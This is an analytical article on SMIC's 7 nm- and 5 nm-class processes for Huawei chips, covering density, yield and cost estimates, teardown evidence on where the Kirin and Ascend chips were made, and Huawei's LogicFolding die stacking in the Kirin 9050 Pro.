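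The fine M0 pitch increases density less than one might expect. N+3 has five M0 wires between the power lines at the top and bottom of a cell, while N+2 and N6 have four. Five wires at a 32.5 nm pitch take up about 163 nm, nearly the same as the 160 nm taken up by four at 40 nm. SMIC therefore used the finer pitch to add a wire, which makes it easier to connect the transistors inside a cell.

This is also why the comparison with Intel's 18A can be misleading. M0 wires make short connections inside cells, while signals between cells travel on M2 and the layers above. Intel has less need for tightly packed M0 wires because its power wiring is on the back of the wafer. Its process supports an M0 pitch of 32 nm, but the first 18A product, a laptop processor called Panther Lake, uses 36 nm because Intel built much of it from larger, faster cells. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows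 smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* points out that Intel also uses a newer type of transistor, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. This gives the gate better control over the current. SMIC needs extra process steps to make its 32.5 nm wires, and its process is still less dense and less efficient than Intel's.

### Speed and power

The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier, according to Ahmad and Wagner. It lags further behind in energy efficiency. In tests of integer arithmetic, Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, so Apple's core does more than five times as much work for the same energy.

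Some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs. Apple's M1, a 2020 processor made on TSMC's 5 nm process, is 57% faster than Huawei's core at about the same power. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, and its clock is only about 16% faster. Apple's newer M5 is 2.7 times as fast as Huawei's core, with 60% more work per cycle and a clock about 1.7 times as fast.

But a chip's design depends partly on the process. A core that does more work per cycle usually needs more transistors, and a denser process fits more of them into the same area. The process also determines what voltage a chip needs to reach a given speed. Switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so a 10% lower voltage cuts it by 19%. Phone benchmarks can't separate these effects. The comparison of identical Arm cores on N+2 suggests that SMIC's transistors themselves may be better than the overall gap implies.

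The Kirin 9030 improved on its predecessor, the Kirin 9020. Its smallest cores are 45% more energy-efficient in integer tests. The middle cores do 17% more integer work per cycle, but their power consumption rose faster than their speed, so their efficiency fell by 7%. Neither type of core could hold its rated top speed in testing, possibly because of heat, power or stability limits. The graphics processor is 70 to 79% faster than the Kirin 9020's, mostly because it has 50% more units and an 11% faster clock. The best current phone chips are about 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast in the same graphics tests.

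Energy efficiency matters even more in AI chips than in phone chips, because AI chips may run near full power for months. Huawei can make up for slow chips by adding others, but each one needs electricity and cooling.

### What N+4 and N+5 would require

If the cells keep the same layout, transistor density varies inversely with the cell height multiplied by the gate pitch. Starting from N+3, the density of a later process would be

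density = 113.4 × (228 × 57) / (new cell height × new gate pitch)

SMIC has not published dimensions for a successor, but Ahmad and Wagner projected two possible further steps. For N+4, they assume a cell height of 198 nm and a gate pitch of 54 nm, which would give 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's N5. For N+5, they assume a cell height of 170 nm and a gate pitch of 53 nm, which would give 163.6 million, about the same as the faster, less dense cells in Intel's 18A.

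To reach N+4, SMIC would probably go back to four M0 wires per cell. Removing one wire saves 32.5 nm, slightly more than the 30 nm needed to bring the cell height from 228 to 198 nm. SMIC would also have to narrow the gap between the two types of transistor in each cell so that they fit the shorter height. Intel and TSMC made that change in Intel 4 and N3, both of which use EUV.

The wiring above would also have to shrink. To keep the same number of M2 wires per cell, SMIC would need to cut the M2 pitch from 40 to about 35 nm, which is too fine for double patterning. M1 would need a pitch of 36 nm to keep three wires for every two gates, and the spacing of its cores would then be almost exactly at the scanner's physical limit. Both layers would probably need quadruple patterning. Together with M0, that would make three quadruple-patterned wiring layers, one more than in Intel's troubled 10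 nm process. SMIC could avoid quadruple patterning on M1 by using a 54 nm pitch, with one wire per gate, but designers would have less freedom in connecting the cells.

N+5 would require SMIC to move the power wiring and some of the transistors' contacts to the back of the wafer. This would relieve crowding on the front, so the M0 pitch could loosen slightly to about 34 nm, making lithography a little easier. But SMIC would have to thin the wafer until it could reach the transistors from behind, align new patterns on the back with structures on the front, and add metal to the back. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+5 to be much more expensive than other companies' processes of similar density.

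SMIC can gain little more from shrinking the gate pitch, since even factories with EUV have not gone much below 48 nm. Huawei plans to achieve larger gains by stacking dies, using a method it calls LogicFolding.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend 950 and 960 chips to use N+3, and thinks the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will probably move to N+4. SMIC would then reach roughly the density that TSMC sold to Huawei in 2020. The projections for N+4 and N+5 are best read as estimates of what is geometrically possible. SemiAnalysis was too optimistic about the density of N+3, and N+4 is a harder step.

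### How good are SMIC's yields?

Estimates of SMIC's yields have differed widely since N+2 appeared. In September 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that they had heard from sources in China that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, twice as many as TSMC's N5 and N6. They admitted this was hearsay but gave some physical evidence for good yields. The transistors and wires looked clean in TechInsights' images, and Kirin 9000S phones differed little in speed. A manufacturer short of good chips would usually accept slower ones, which would make the phones vary more.

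Others were far more pessimistic. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC's yield was less than a third of TSMC's. A summary by Fred Chen on the industry forum SemiWiki attributes the figure to people close to Chinese chip firms. Asia Times cited unnamed engineers who thought SMIC might achieve 50% at 7 nm and 30 to 40% at 5 nm. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, doubted that SMIC could make such chips in large numbers without EUV. "The yield is going to kill you," he told Bloomberg, as quoted by Fortune (2024). US officials said at the time that they had seen no evidence of 7 nm production "at scale".

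The Financial Times figure of "a third of TSMC's yield" is plausible for AI chips but not for phone chips, because their dies differ so much in size. At the 0.09 defects per square centimetre that TSMC used as a baseline for N7, about 88% of 137 mm² phone dies would work. A third of that is 29%, which implies about 0.9 defects per square centimetre at SMIC. At that density, only about one in 370 of the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C would work, and SMIC could hardly have made them. If the figure instead refers to these large dies, TSMC's yield would be about 55% and SMIC's about 18%, which is believable.

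Later estimates cover the AI chips directly. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) summarises a Reuters report that put the 910C's yield at 20%, and gives a reported yield of 50% for the older 910B. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that yields on Huawei's latest AI chips had doubled to nearly 40% in a year. The newspaper's sources were two people with knowledge of the matter, according to the technology site Wccftech. Morgan Stanley estimated a yield of 30% for the 910B in 2025, rising to 70% by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

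The 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two of the same kind, so the yield formula can convert each of these percentages into a defect density.

| Date | Origin of the estimate | Estimate | Defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | SemiAnalysis, unnamed sources in China | N+2 | 0.14, as stated |
| November 2024 | Reuters, unnamed sources | 910C, 20% | 0.24 |
| November 2024 | Trivium China, origin not given | 910B, 50% | 0.10 |
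| February 2025 | Financial Times, two unnamed people | 910C, nearly 40% | 0.14 |
| 2025 | Morgan Stanley, analysts' estimate | 910B, 30% | 0.18 |
| Forecast for 2027 | Morgan Stanley, analysts' estimate | 910B, 70% | 0.05 |

Excluding the forecast, the estimates imply 0.10 to 0.24 defects per square centimetre, roughly one to three times TSMC's N7 baseline. At those densities, 72 to 87% of phone dies the size of the Kirin 9020 would work. This is consistent with Huawei having sold several generations of phones with these chips. It also explains how SemiAnalysis could call N+2's yield good in 2023, while *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) called SMIC's 7 nm yields poor, partly because Ascend dies are so large.

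The agreement between these estimates is weaker than it looks, because nobody has said exactly what the percentages count. If the 910B and 910C use the same die, that die can't have had yields of both 50% and 20% in late 2024. The 910C figure may count finished packages instead of dies. If half of all dies work and a factory pairs them without testing first, only a quarter of the pairs will have two good dies. But manufacturers normally test dies before packaging, so this may not be what happened.

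The word "defective" is also ambiguous. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* describes a Korean report on the 910B that some translation software rendered as saying four in five chips were unusable, and other software as saying four in five had defects. A chip with defects may still be saleable with some cores switched off. Morgan Stanley's 70% is a reasonable target if it includes such chips, but if it counts only perfect dies, SMIC would have to do better than TSMC's N7 baseline within two years.

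It is also unclear whether a yield figure for the 910C describes SMIC's manufacturing because, according to SemiAnalysis, TSMC made 2.9 million of the dies for Huawei's Ascend chips.

There is even less evidence about N+3 itself. Tom's Hardware reported that Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expected it to face "significant yield challenges" because of its fine wires, but he was judging from the chip's structure. According to Wccftech, an anonymous poster on the Chinese site Weibo put SMIC's "5 nm" yield at 60 to 70%, which others disputed. Wccftech also relayed an estimate by the South Korean broker Kiwoom Securities of a third of TSMC's yield at 5 nm. The Financial Times had published the same ratio earlier, so Kiwoom's estimate may not be independent.

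If N+3's defect density matched the estimates for N+2, about 38 to 66% of the 400 mm² dies for the Ascend 950 would work. The extra steps for N+3's wiring probably lower the true figure, at least at first, while experience and spare cores raise it.

SMIC's accounts don't settle the matter. Its gross margin fell from 22.0% to 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025. The company attributed the drop mainly to depreciation of new equipment, while the Chinese news site Sina attributed it to low 7 nm yields, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026). The margin covers everything SMIC makes, including large volumes of older chips, so both explanations could be partly right.

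### What a working die costs

The only published breakdown of the extra cost comes from a 2023 model by Patel and colleagues. They estimated that making 5 nm-class chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60%. Lithography is about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer at 5 nm, so the total would rise by 17 to 18%, which they rounded to about 20%. They noted that lower yield would raise costs further.

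If a SMIC wafer cost 20% more to process and had 0.14 defects per square centimetre, against 0.07 at TSMC, a working 137 mm² phone die would cost about 1.3 times as much as TSMC's, and a working 665 mm² AI die about 1.9 times as much. If SMIC's yield were instead a third of TSMC's, a working die would cost 3.6 times as much. The engineers cited by Asia Times thought that 5 nm chips made with DUV could cost several times as much as those made with EUV. Cost estimates therefore differ mostly because yield estimates do, and the added exposures raise costs mainly by causing defects.

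The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm products. That ratio of 1.4 to 1.5 falls between the 1.3 and 1.9 in the example, but SMIC's prices are not a direct measure of its costs, because it receives state support and its customers have had no other Chinese supplier at this level.

Morgan Stanley's estimate that each 910B would cost Huawei 50,000 yuan in 2025 is even less useful for estimating SMIC's costs. A wafer has room for about 80 of these dies, so at a 30% yield it would produce 24 chips worth 1.2 million yuan. No foundry charges close to that much for a wafer, so most of the 50,000 yuan must be for something other than processing silicon, such as memory, packaging or profit.

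A count of N+3's masks would show how many exposures SMIC needs. TechInsights says in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* that it has reconstructed the complete set, but it sells the results to subscribers. An outsider with that count would still have to guess the yield.

### A second manufacturer

Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may soon join SMIC in making advanced chips. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong on government orders. Reuters had reported in March 2026 that Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali was preparing a 7 nm process at a Shanghai plant with Huawei's help. The Reuters story, which Dawn carried as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), relies on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not determine where the process came from or how efficient it was. In *China's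 #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, heise online judged it plausible that Huali was adopting SMIC's process.

A licence would save Huali years of development, but Huali would still have to get the process working on its own machines. Some of those may be Chinese, since the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier has been helping. TrendForce reports that the US Commerce Department has sent letters to block equipment shipments to Huali, and that Huawei plans to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Huali.

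Huali aimed to have capacity for a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. That is a small volume for a chip factory, but it could supply many AI chips. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm², so if half of them worked, 3,000 wafers a month would supply the logic dies for roughly 100,000 two-die chips the size of the Ascend 950 each month.

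## The Kirin X90 and the Ascend 910C: how claims about a chip's origin are checked

Two teardowns established that SMIC made the Kirin 9030 on N+3, but news about a chip usually spreads before anyone has looked inside it. As a result, many people drew wrong conclusions about two other Huawei chips in 2025. SMIC made the Kirin X90, a laptop processor, on the older N+2 process, but press reports described it as a 5 nm chip. Analysts who opened samples of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip that year, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, though many people thought the chip was Chinese-made.

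### The Kirin X90

The X90 first became public in March 2025, in a Chinese state security assessment. Tom's Hardware expected it to be a 7 nm chip (*New Huawei Kirin X90 chip revealed in state report*). Huawei launched laptops with the X90 in May but did not say which process the chip used.

On 25 May, Ganti (2025), in *Huawei's newest Kirin X90 chip allegedly manufactured on new SMIC 5 nm node*, reported that a Chinese television channel had called the X90 a 5 nm chip, which would very likely mean N+3. PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear to build Huawei's new 5nm chip* attributed the claim to the state broadcaster CCTV, but only through a leaker's post on X. Another X user gave a density of 125 million transistors per square millimetre. Both articles also repeated an unnamed analyst's figures of 3,000 wafers a month and a 20% yield for SMIC's 5 nm production.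 A day later, Wang's headline, *Huawei's first HarmonyOS PC with 5nm Kirin X90 chip*, stated 5 nm as fact.

Ganti advised readers to wait for a teardown. Huawei laptops had caused this confusion before. TSMC had supplied Huawei with 5 nm chips until it cut the company off in 2020 (Taipei Times, 2024), and when one of those old chips appeared in a later laptop, some people took it as proof of a Chinese 5 nm process.

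TechInsights' teardown article of 23 June, *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025), identified the chip's process as N+2, which Huawei had used in its phones since August 2023. The article gave no measurements, but N+2 is easy to tell from N+3 because its gates are 6 nm further apart, which adds up to 120 nm over a row of 20 gates. The rumoured density fitted neither process: it was about a third higher than N+2's and 10% higher than N+3's. A later PhoneArena article corrected the story, but its headline attributed to Huawei a claim the company had never made.

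TechInsights also wrote, on weaker evidence, that the finding "likely means" SMIC could not yet make a 5 nm-equivalent process at scale. The laptop showed which process Huawei had chosen for one product, probably many months earlier, and was poor evidence of what else SMIC was about to produce. Huawei launched its N+3 phones that November. If each of 60 or more lithography layers adds a day and a half, a wafer needs at least three months in the factory, so SMIC probably started wafers for those phones by July or August.

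### The Ascend 910C

Each 910C contains two of the logic dies that Huawei also sells singly as the 910B, so the question of who made them first arose with the 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* described photographs of a 910B die and presented it as made by SMIC and very different from the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made. In October 2024, however, TechInsights took a 910B apart and found a TSMC die, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024).

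Huawei and TSMC both denied working together in recent years, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* reported. But TSMC had alerted the US Commerce Department to a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*.

A year later TechInsights found that TSMC had also made the logic dies in the 910C. The high-bandwidth memory was an older type, HBM2E, from Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) published the findings on 3 October. TSMC told Bloomberg that the dies appeared to match those TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making them.

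Huawei got the dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. A contract chipmaker works from files that its customer supplies, so Sophgo could order Huawei's design as if the design were its own. According to Bloomberg, Sophgo did not disclose that it would resell the dies to Huawei. TSMC later stopped supplying Sophgo, and the US government put sanctions on Sophgo.

The usual figure for the stockpile, 2.9 million dies, comes from SemiAnalysis. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) estimated that Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, and that the dies would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the US think tank CSIS, cites government officials for a lower but compatible figure of more than 2 million dies.

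Huawei is thought to have paid $500 million, which allows a rough check of these estimates. At $10,000 per wafer, a typical price for 7 nm, that buys 50,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 of these dies, and at the defect density TSMC used as its N7 baseline, about 55% would be free of defects. That gives 2.2 million dies, close to the officials' figure. Dies with a few faulty cores could make up much of the difference from 2.9 million. The two estimates may therefore describe the same wafers, but nobody has published the shipping records that would show whether they do.

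Huawei built up its memory stockpile more openly. The United States announced its controls on HBM in December 2024, months after the press had reported the plan, and began enforcing them at the end of that month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and enforcement, and that China's total reached 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs with eight stacks each.

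More memory arrived after the ban, they say, because companies could still legally export finished chips that contained it. The distributor CoAsia sold Samsung memory to a design company, Faraday, which had it packaged beside a cheap logic die and shipped to China. Buyers there could melt the solder to remove the memory.

SMIC also makes dies for the 910B and 910C, so calling these chips domestic was only partly wrong. But Huawei also uses stockpiled TSMC dies, which Patel and colleagues expected in September 2025 to run out within nine months. Epoch AI likewise assumes that Huawei will use up its foreign stockpile during 2026. Counting all the 910Cs made in 2025 as Chinese production would therefore lead to an overestimate of what SMIC could make in 2026.

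### Ranking the evidence

How useful a piece of evidence is depends on the question. The table ranks eight kinds of evidence by how well they identify the process that made a chip, and the right-hand column shows how useful each kind is for estimating a factory's output.

| Evidence | Identifying the process | Estimating output |
|---|---|---|
| Electron-microscope cross-sections | Strong | None |
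| Die photographs | Moderate | None |
| Company statements | Weak, unless they go against the company's interest | Weak |
| Package markings | Weak | Weak |
| Benchmark scores | Weak | None |
| Press reports from unnamed sources | Weak | Moderate, and often the only evidence |
| Tool purchases | Very weak | Moderate, as an upper limit |
| Financial filings | None | Moderate, for a company as a whole |

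Checks on a chip's origin start with cross-sections because a factory can't disguise the dimensions of what it has made. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* notes that N+2 is said to be a close copy of TSMC's N7. But its gates are 6 nm further apart than N7's, which is enough to distinguish dies made on the two processes.

Chip dimensions also rule out a newer rumour in the case of the Kirin 9030. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) reports talk in China in late 2025 that any real 5 nm production was coming from TSMC through third parties. The Kirin 9030's gate pitch and cell height match no known TSMC process, and the alternating widths of its narrowest wires point to quadruple patterning, which TSMC avoided for wiring.

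A die photograph shows the die's size and the layout of its cores and memory blocks. If two chips contain the same block, comparing its area in each gives a fair idea of their relative density. But an optical photograph can't resolve gates or wires a few tens of nanometres apart. The 910B photographs showed that Huawei had changed the design, because the chip had fewer cores than the Ascend 910, but they couldn't show which factory had made the die.

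A company's statement is most useful when it is specific and awkward for the company. TSMC had a strong reason to distance itself from the 910C, so its remark that the dies appeared to match the ones from 2024 is good evidence. Its statement that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 may also have been literally accurate, since its customer was Sophgo, but it was misleading about where TSMC's dies had gone.

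The markings on a package usually give a brand, a model and a date code. The brand shows who sold the chip, so Huawei's name appears whether the die came from Shanghai or Taiwan. Date codes can also mislead. In 2023, some observers read "2035" on the Kirin 9000S as week 35 of 2020 and concluded that Huawei was using up old TSMC chips. A teardown then showed that SMIC had made the chip on its N+2 process.

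Benchmarks measure a chip's design and process together, so extra cores or a higher power limit can look like a better process. The features a chip supports can be more informative. When Huawei presented a newer laptop chip, the Kirin XE90, in July 2026, it advertised 23% higher single-core performance than the X90. The XE90 also supported ray tracing, a graphics technique for which the X90 has no hardware. Largely for that reason, Notebookcheck concluded that the XE90 was a new design and not just a faster X90, though this doesn't identify the process used to make it.

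Unnamed sources can know things that outsiders can't measure, but readers can't tell how the sources know them. For example, industry sources told CSIS that the Financial Times' figure of nearly 40% for SMIC's AI chip yield was wrong, and that the yield was still 20%. CSIS suggests that the higher number may include chips that work with reduced performance.

Press reports also tend to lose their caveats as they spread. Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* mentioned a possible $1 billion fine for TSMC, while Notebookcheck wrote that the company "got fined". Ten articles about the X90 could all go back to one television broadcast, so the number of reports didn't show how strong the evidence was.

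The chipmaking tools a factory has bought limit how much it can produce, but it may produce far less. CSIS's sources said in December 2024 that SMIC had enough immersion scanners for 85,000 wafers a month across two plants, about half of them at the plant that makes 7 nm chips. SMIC was processing only about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm because it lacked American machines for etching, deposition and inspection.

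The recorded buyer of a chipmaking machine may also not be its user. According to CSIS, two other Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, told American suppliers that they would use their machines only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. SMIC then bought machines from them for its 7 nm plant.

Financial filings are audited, but they combine figures that an analyst wants to separate, as SMIC's gross margin does. Huawei, as American Affairs points out, is privately held. Sophgo is thought to have paid TSMC $500 million, about half a percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue and far too little for an outsider to notice. Smaller companies' accounts can be more revealing. Patel and colleagues cited a sudden jump in CoAsia's revenue just after the HBM ban as evidence for the re-export route. The jump supports their account, but revenue figures can't show who ended up with the memory.

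### What one chip cannot show

A teardown can prove that a process exists and show what it can print, but it can't measure yield, because only chips that passed their tests are sold. A chip from a wafer on which 90% of the dies failed may look the same under a microscope as one from a wafer on which 10% failed.

A teardown cannot measure the cost of a working die, because that cost depends on yield as well as on the number of process steps.

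Sales of a product put a lower limit on how many working chips were made, but a company could sell an expensive phone in large numbers even if its chip factory had a terrible yield. If Huawei sold 10 million phones a year with a processor the size of the Kirin 9020, SMIC would need about 2,600 wafers a month at a 70% yield, or about 9,000 at a 20% yield. Even at the production figures in the X90 rumour, 3,000 wafers a month and a 20% yield, SMIC could make more than three million such processors a year.

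Small samples also make it hard to say where most of a company's chips come from. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others had TSMC dies, but they did not say how many chips that was. If SMIC had made the dies for half of all such chips, three picked at random would all have TSMC dies one time in eight. Even if ten out of ten had TSMC dies, SMIC could still have made about a quarter of the total, at the usual 95% confidence level. Analysts also can't pick at random, because they have to test whatever chips they can get, and several may come from the same early shipment.

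### Reasons to overstate and to conceal

TechInsights notes that SMIC has published no roadmap mentioning a 5 nm or 6 nm process. The company has good reason to keep quiet. Making 7 nm chips with American equipment already breaks US rules, according to CSIS, and publicity could lead to tighter controls. American Affairs reports that in 2024 the Chinese chip industry's association also advised its members to be careful when talking to foreigners. Journalists and leakers therefore attach labels such as "5 nm" to SMIC's processes, with no official definition to check them against.

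Huawei has reason to look self-sufficient, because it wants Chinese customers to buy Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's and it depends on state support. According to CSIS, its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about China's lack of advanced chip production. If SemiAnalysis is right, most of Huawei's AI chips still contained TSMC dies at that time. Huawei also has reason to conceal any intermediary it uses, because it would probably lose an intermediary that was revealed. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still having data-centre processors and networking chips made at TSMC through shell companies.

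On 9 October 2025, six days after the 910C findings became public, China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity list". China Daily's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) says the listing bars the listed firms from trading with China or making new investments there. It also bars people and organisations in China from doing business with them, and in particular from sending them data or sensitive information.

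China's commerce ministry accused the listed firms of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. It didn't say which accusation applied to TechInsights. American Affairs attributes the listing to the firm's reporting on Huawei-designed chips made at TSMC. The timing fits that explanation, but the same list included makers of drone equipment, so the ministry may have started preparing it before the reporting came out.

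The listing has not stopped TechInsights from studying Chinese phones. Both of its Kirin 9030 analyses came after the listing. AI chips may be harder to obtain. Anyone can buy a phone and send it abroad, but Huawei sells Ascend chips mostly to companies that install them in data centres, and a Chinese company that passed one to TechInsights would now be breaking the law.

Teardown firms have their own interests. TechInsights sells its measurements, so most readers can't check its work. It released its 910C analyses to paying subscribers in August 2025, more than a month before the main findings appeared in the press.

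SemiAnalysis publishes more of its measurements, but it sells research too, and it argues for stricter export controls in the same articles where it estimates Huawei's stockpiles. It opened its own teardown laboratory in 2026 to compete with TechInsights. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38% on density* reports SemiAnalysis' claim that TechInsights is up for sale and has underinvested in equipment, but nobody has officially confirmed this.

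These interests are a bigger worry for forecasts than for measurements. A competitor can buy the same phone and repeat a measurement, and the two firms' findings on the Kirin 9030 agree, but nobody outside Huawei and its suppliers can repeat a count of Huawei's stockpile.

### What would confirm volume production

The Ascend 950 is a better test of SMIC's production than the 910C was, because its logic dies are a new, smaller design and can't have come from the Sophgo stockpile. If analysts obtained 950s made in several months, from unrelated buyers, and found N+3's dimensions in all of them, that would be strong evidence of steady production in China. A single early sample wouldn't be strong evidence, since a factory can make a few thousand working chips at almost any yield if its customer will pay for the wafers.

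Sales to customers other than Huawei would also be evidence about yields, especially sales of large dies at prices close to those of competing chips, because very low yields would make such sales hard to sustain without heavy subsidies. A product line that gradually moved to larger dies, or to versions with fewer cores switched off, would be another useful sign, because both become affordable as defects fall.

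Analysts would still need a count to establish how many chips SMIC makes. They could add up the chips that cloud companies and data centres have installed, or count phones sold, and work back to the number of wafers needed. They could then compare the result with an estimate based on SMIC's equipment, its wafer shipments and the available memory. The two totals would be convincing if they agreed, provided that the yield figure in one was not taken from the other.

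## The Kirin 9050 Pro: stacking dies instead of shrinking transistors

Huawei launched its newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, on 7 September 2026, according to TrendForce. Huawei says the chip has over 50% more transistors per square millimetre than the Kirin 9030, even though SMIC has no process in production finer than N+3. Huawei divided the circuits between two dies and bonded one on top of the other, a method it calls LogicFolding. It plans to use the same method in its AI chips from about 2030.

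### Shorter delays instead of smaller features

He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, set out the reasoning in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026). Her argument is that smaller transistors were useful because they saved time. They switched faster, and signals had less far to travel. A company that can't shrink its transistors can still look for other ways to save time. She uses the Greek letter τ (tau) for the typical delay at each level of a system, from a transistor that switches in a picosecond to a data centre that responds in a second. Each generation should then satisfy

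next τ = current τ / α

where α is the speed-up. Huawei's experience so far suggests an α of about 1.3 per year for phones and up to 10 for AI systems.

Huawei calls this the tau scaling law, but it is closer to a target, since nothing in the formula determines α. Hutcheson wrote in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (TechInsights, 2026) that "there's little new here", and Ahmad and Wagner note that other companies call the approach system-technology co-optimisation. LogicFolding is more specific, and outsiders can check parts of it.

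A processor's clock can run only as fast as its slowest path allows. Between two ticks, a signal has to leave one flip-flop, pass through a series of gates and wires, and arrive at the next flip-flop. Much of the delay comes from the wires. A wire's resistance and capacitance grow with its length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the delay. Designers limit the delay by adding buffers, small circuits that restore the signal, but buffers take up space and use power.

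Folding a circuit shortens its wires. If a designer splits a square block evenly between two stacked square layers, the footprint halves and each side becomes about 71% as long. A typical wire should therefore become about 29% shorter. He Tingbo reports a reduction of about 30% on a representative core. Some critical paths gain much more, because a short vertical connection can replace most of a long horizontal route.

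### Bonding two wafers

Stacked dies need a huge number of connections between them, which Huawei makes by hybrid bonding. The factory finishes two wafers separately, each with small copper pads set into a flat layer of oxide. It aligns the wafers face to face, presses them together and heats them. The oxide surfaces bond, and the copper pads expand until they touch and fuse.

In some of today's most advanced stacked logic chips, these pads are about 10 micrometres (µm) apart, according to He Tingbo's *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026). In the Kirin 9050 Pro they are 1.5 µm apart. A 121 mm² die has room for about 54 million pads at that pitch, which fits the company's count of more than 50 million in 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026). Only 10 to 15% of the pads carry signals. The rest presumably carry power, act as spares or help keep the surface even.

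The top wires on each die are only 0.72 µm apart. If the pads are much further apart than the wires, signals have to travel sideways to reach a pad, which adds back some of the wire that folding was meant to remove. He Tingbo wants the pad pitch to be less than three times the wire pitch, and ideally equal to it. Huawei has made test chips with a 1 µm pad pitch for its 2027 processor and expects to reach 0.72 µm within three years.

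None of this needs EUV. The pads are about 46 times further apart than the finest wires in N+3, and Huawei made them with equipment intended for 40 nm chips. The hard parts are keeping the wafers flat and clean and aligning them to within half a micrometre.

### Huawei's power figures

The September paper uses Huawei's own measurements to compare the new chip, which it calls "Kirin 2026", with the Kirin 9030 Pro. It reports that density rose from about 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. At the same performance, the neural processor (the part that runs AI models) used 66% less power, the graphics processor 58% less and the fast processor cores 41% less.

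He Tingbo compares the energy spent on moving signals to a commute, and argues that folding saves power by shortening it. The figures suggest that lower voltage mattered more. A chip's switching power is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

and shorter wires directly reduce only the capacitance. In the fast core, the voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 volts, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, and the clock ran 9% slower. These two changes alone would cut power by 39%, nearly all of the reported 41%.

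Folding could still account for much of the improvement. Shorter wires save time, which lets a designer lower the voltage even though the transistors then switch more slowly. A 9% slower clock would not normally allow such a large voltage cut, so shorter wires probably helped, although the core's design may also have improved.

The neural processor is weaker evidence for folding. Huawei replaced one large core and two small ones with four large cores, then ran them at a 63% lower clock speed and at 0.55 volts instead of 0.85. Any designer with spare silicon can do the same without stacking. He Tingbo also reports that the neural processor's power per square millimetre of footprint fell by 73%. Since its total power fell by 66%, its footprint must have grown by about a quarter. If it fills that footprint on both dies, it uses about 2.5 times as much silicon as before.

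Huawei can also use the gains to increase speed. The neural processor can do 141% more work than its predecessor at full power, and the processor's top clock speed rose by 12.7%, from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz. TrendForce reports a 42% improvement in overall performance, but Huawei was comparing the new phone with one that used the older Kirin 9020.

### Two dies, and how much of the logic they share

Kurnal Insights, a group that photographs chips, published pictures of both dies on 30 September. Each measures 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or about 121 mm², according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Together they contain about 241 mm² of silicon, around 70% more than the Kirin 9030.

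One die holds mostly logic and the other mostly cache, the fast memory close to a processor's cores. The video channel Geekerwan also had a laboratory cut a chip open. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the cache die also contains input/output circuits and clock generators. Outside analysts think SMIC made the logic die on N+3 and the cache die on the older N+2.

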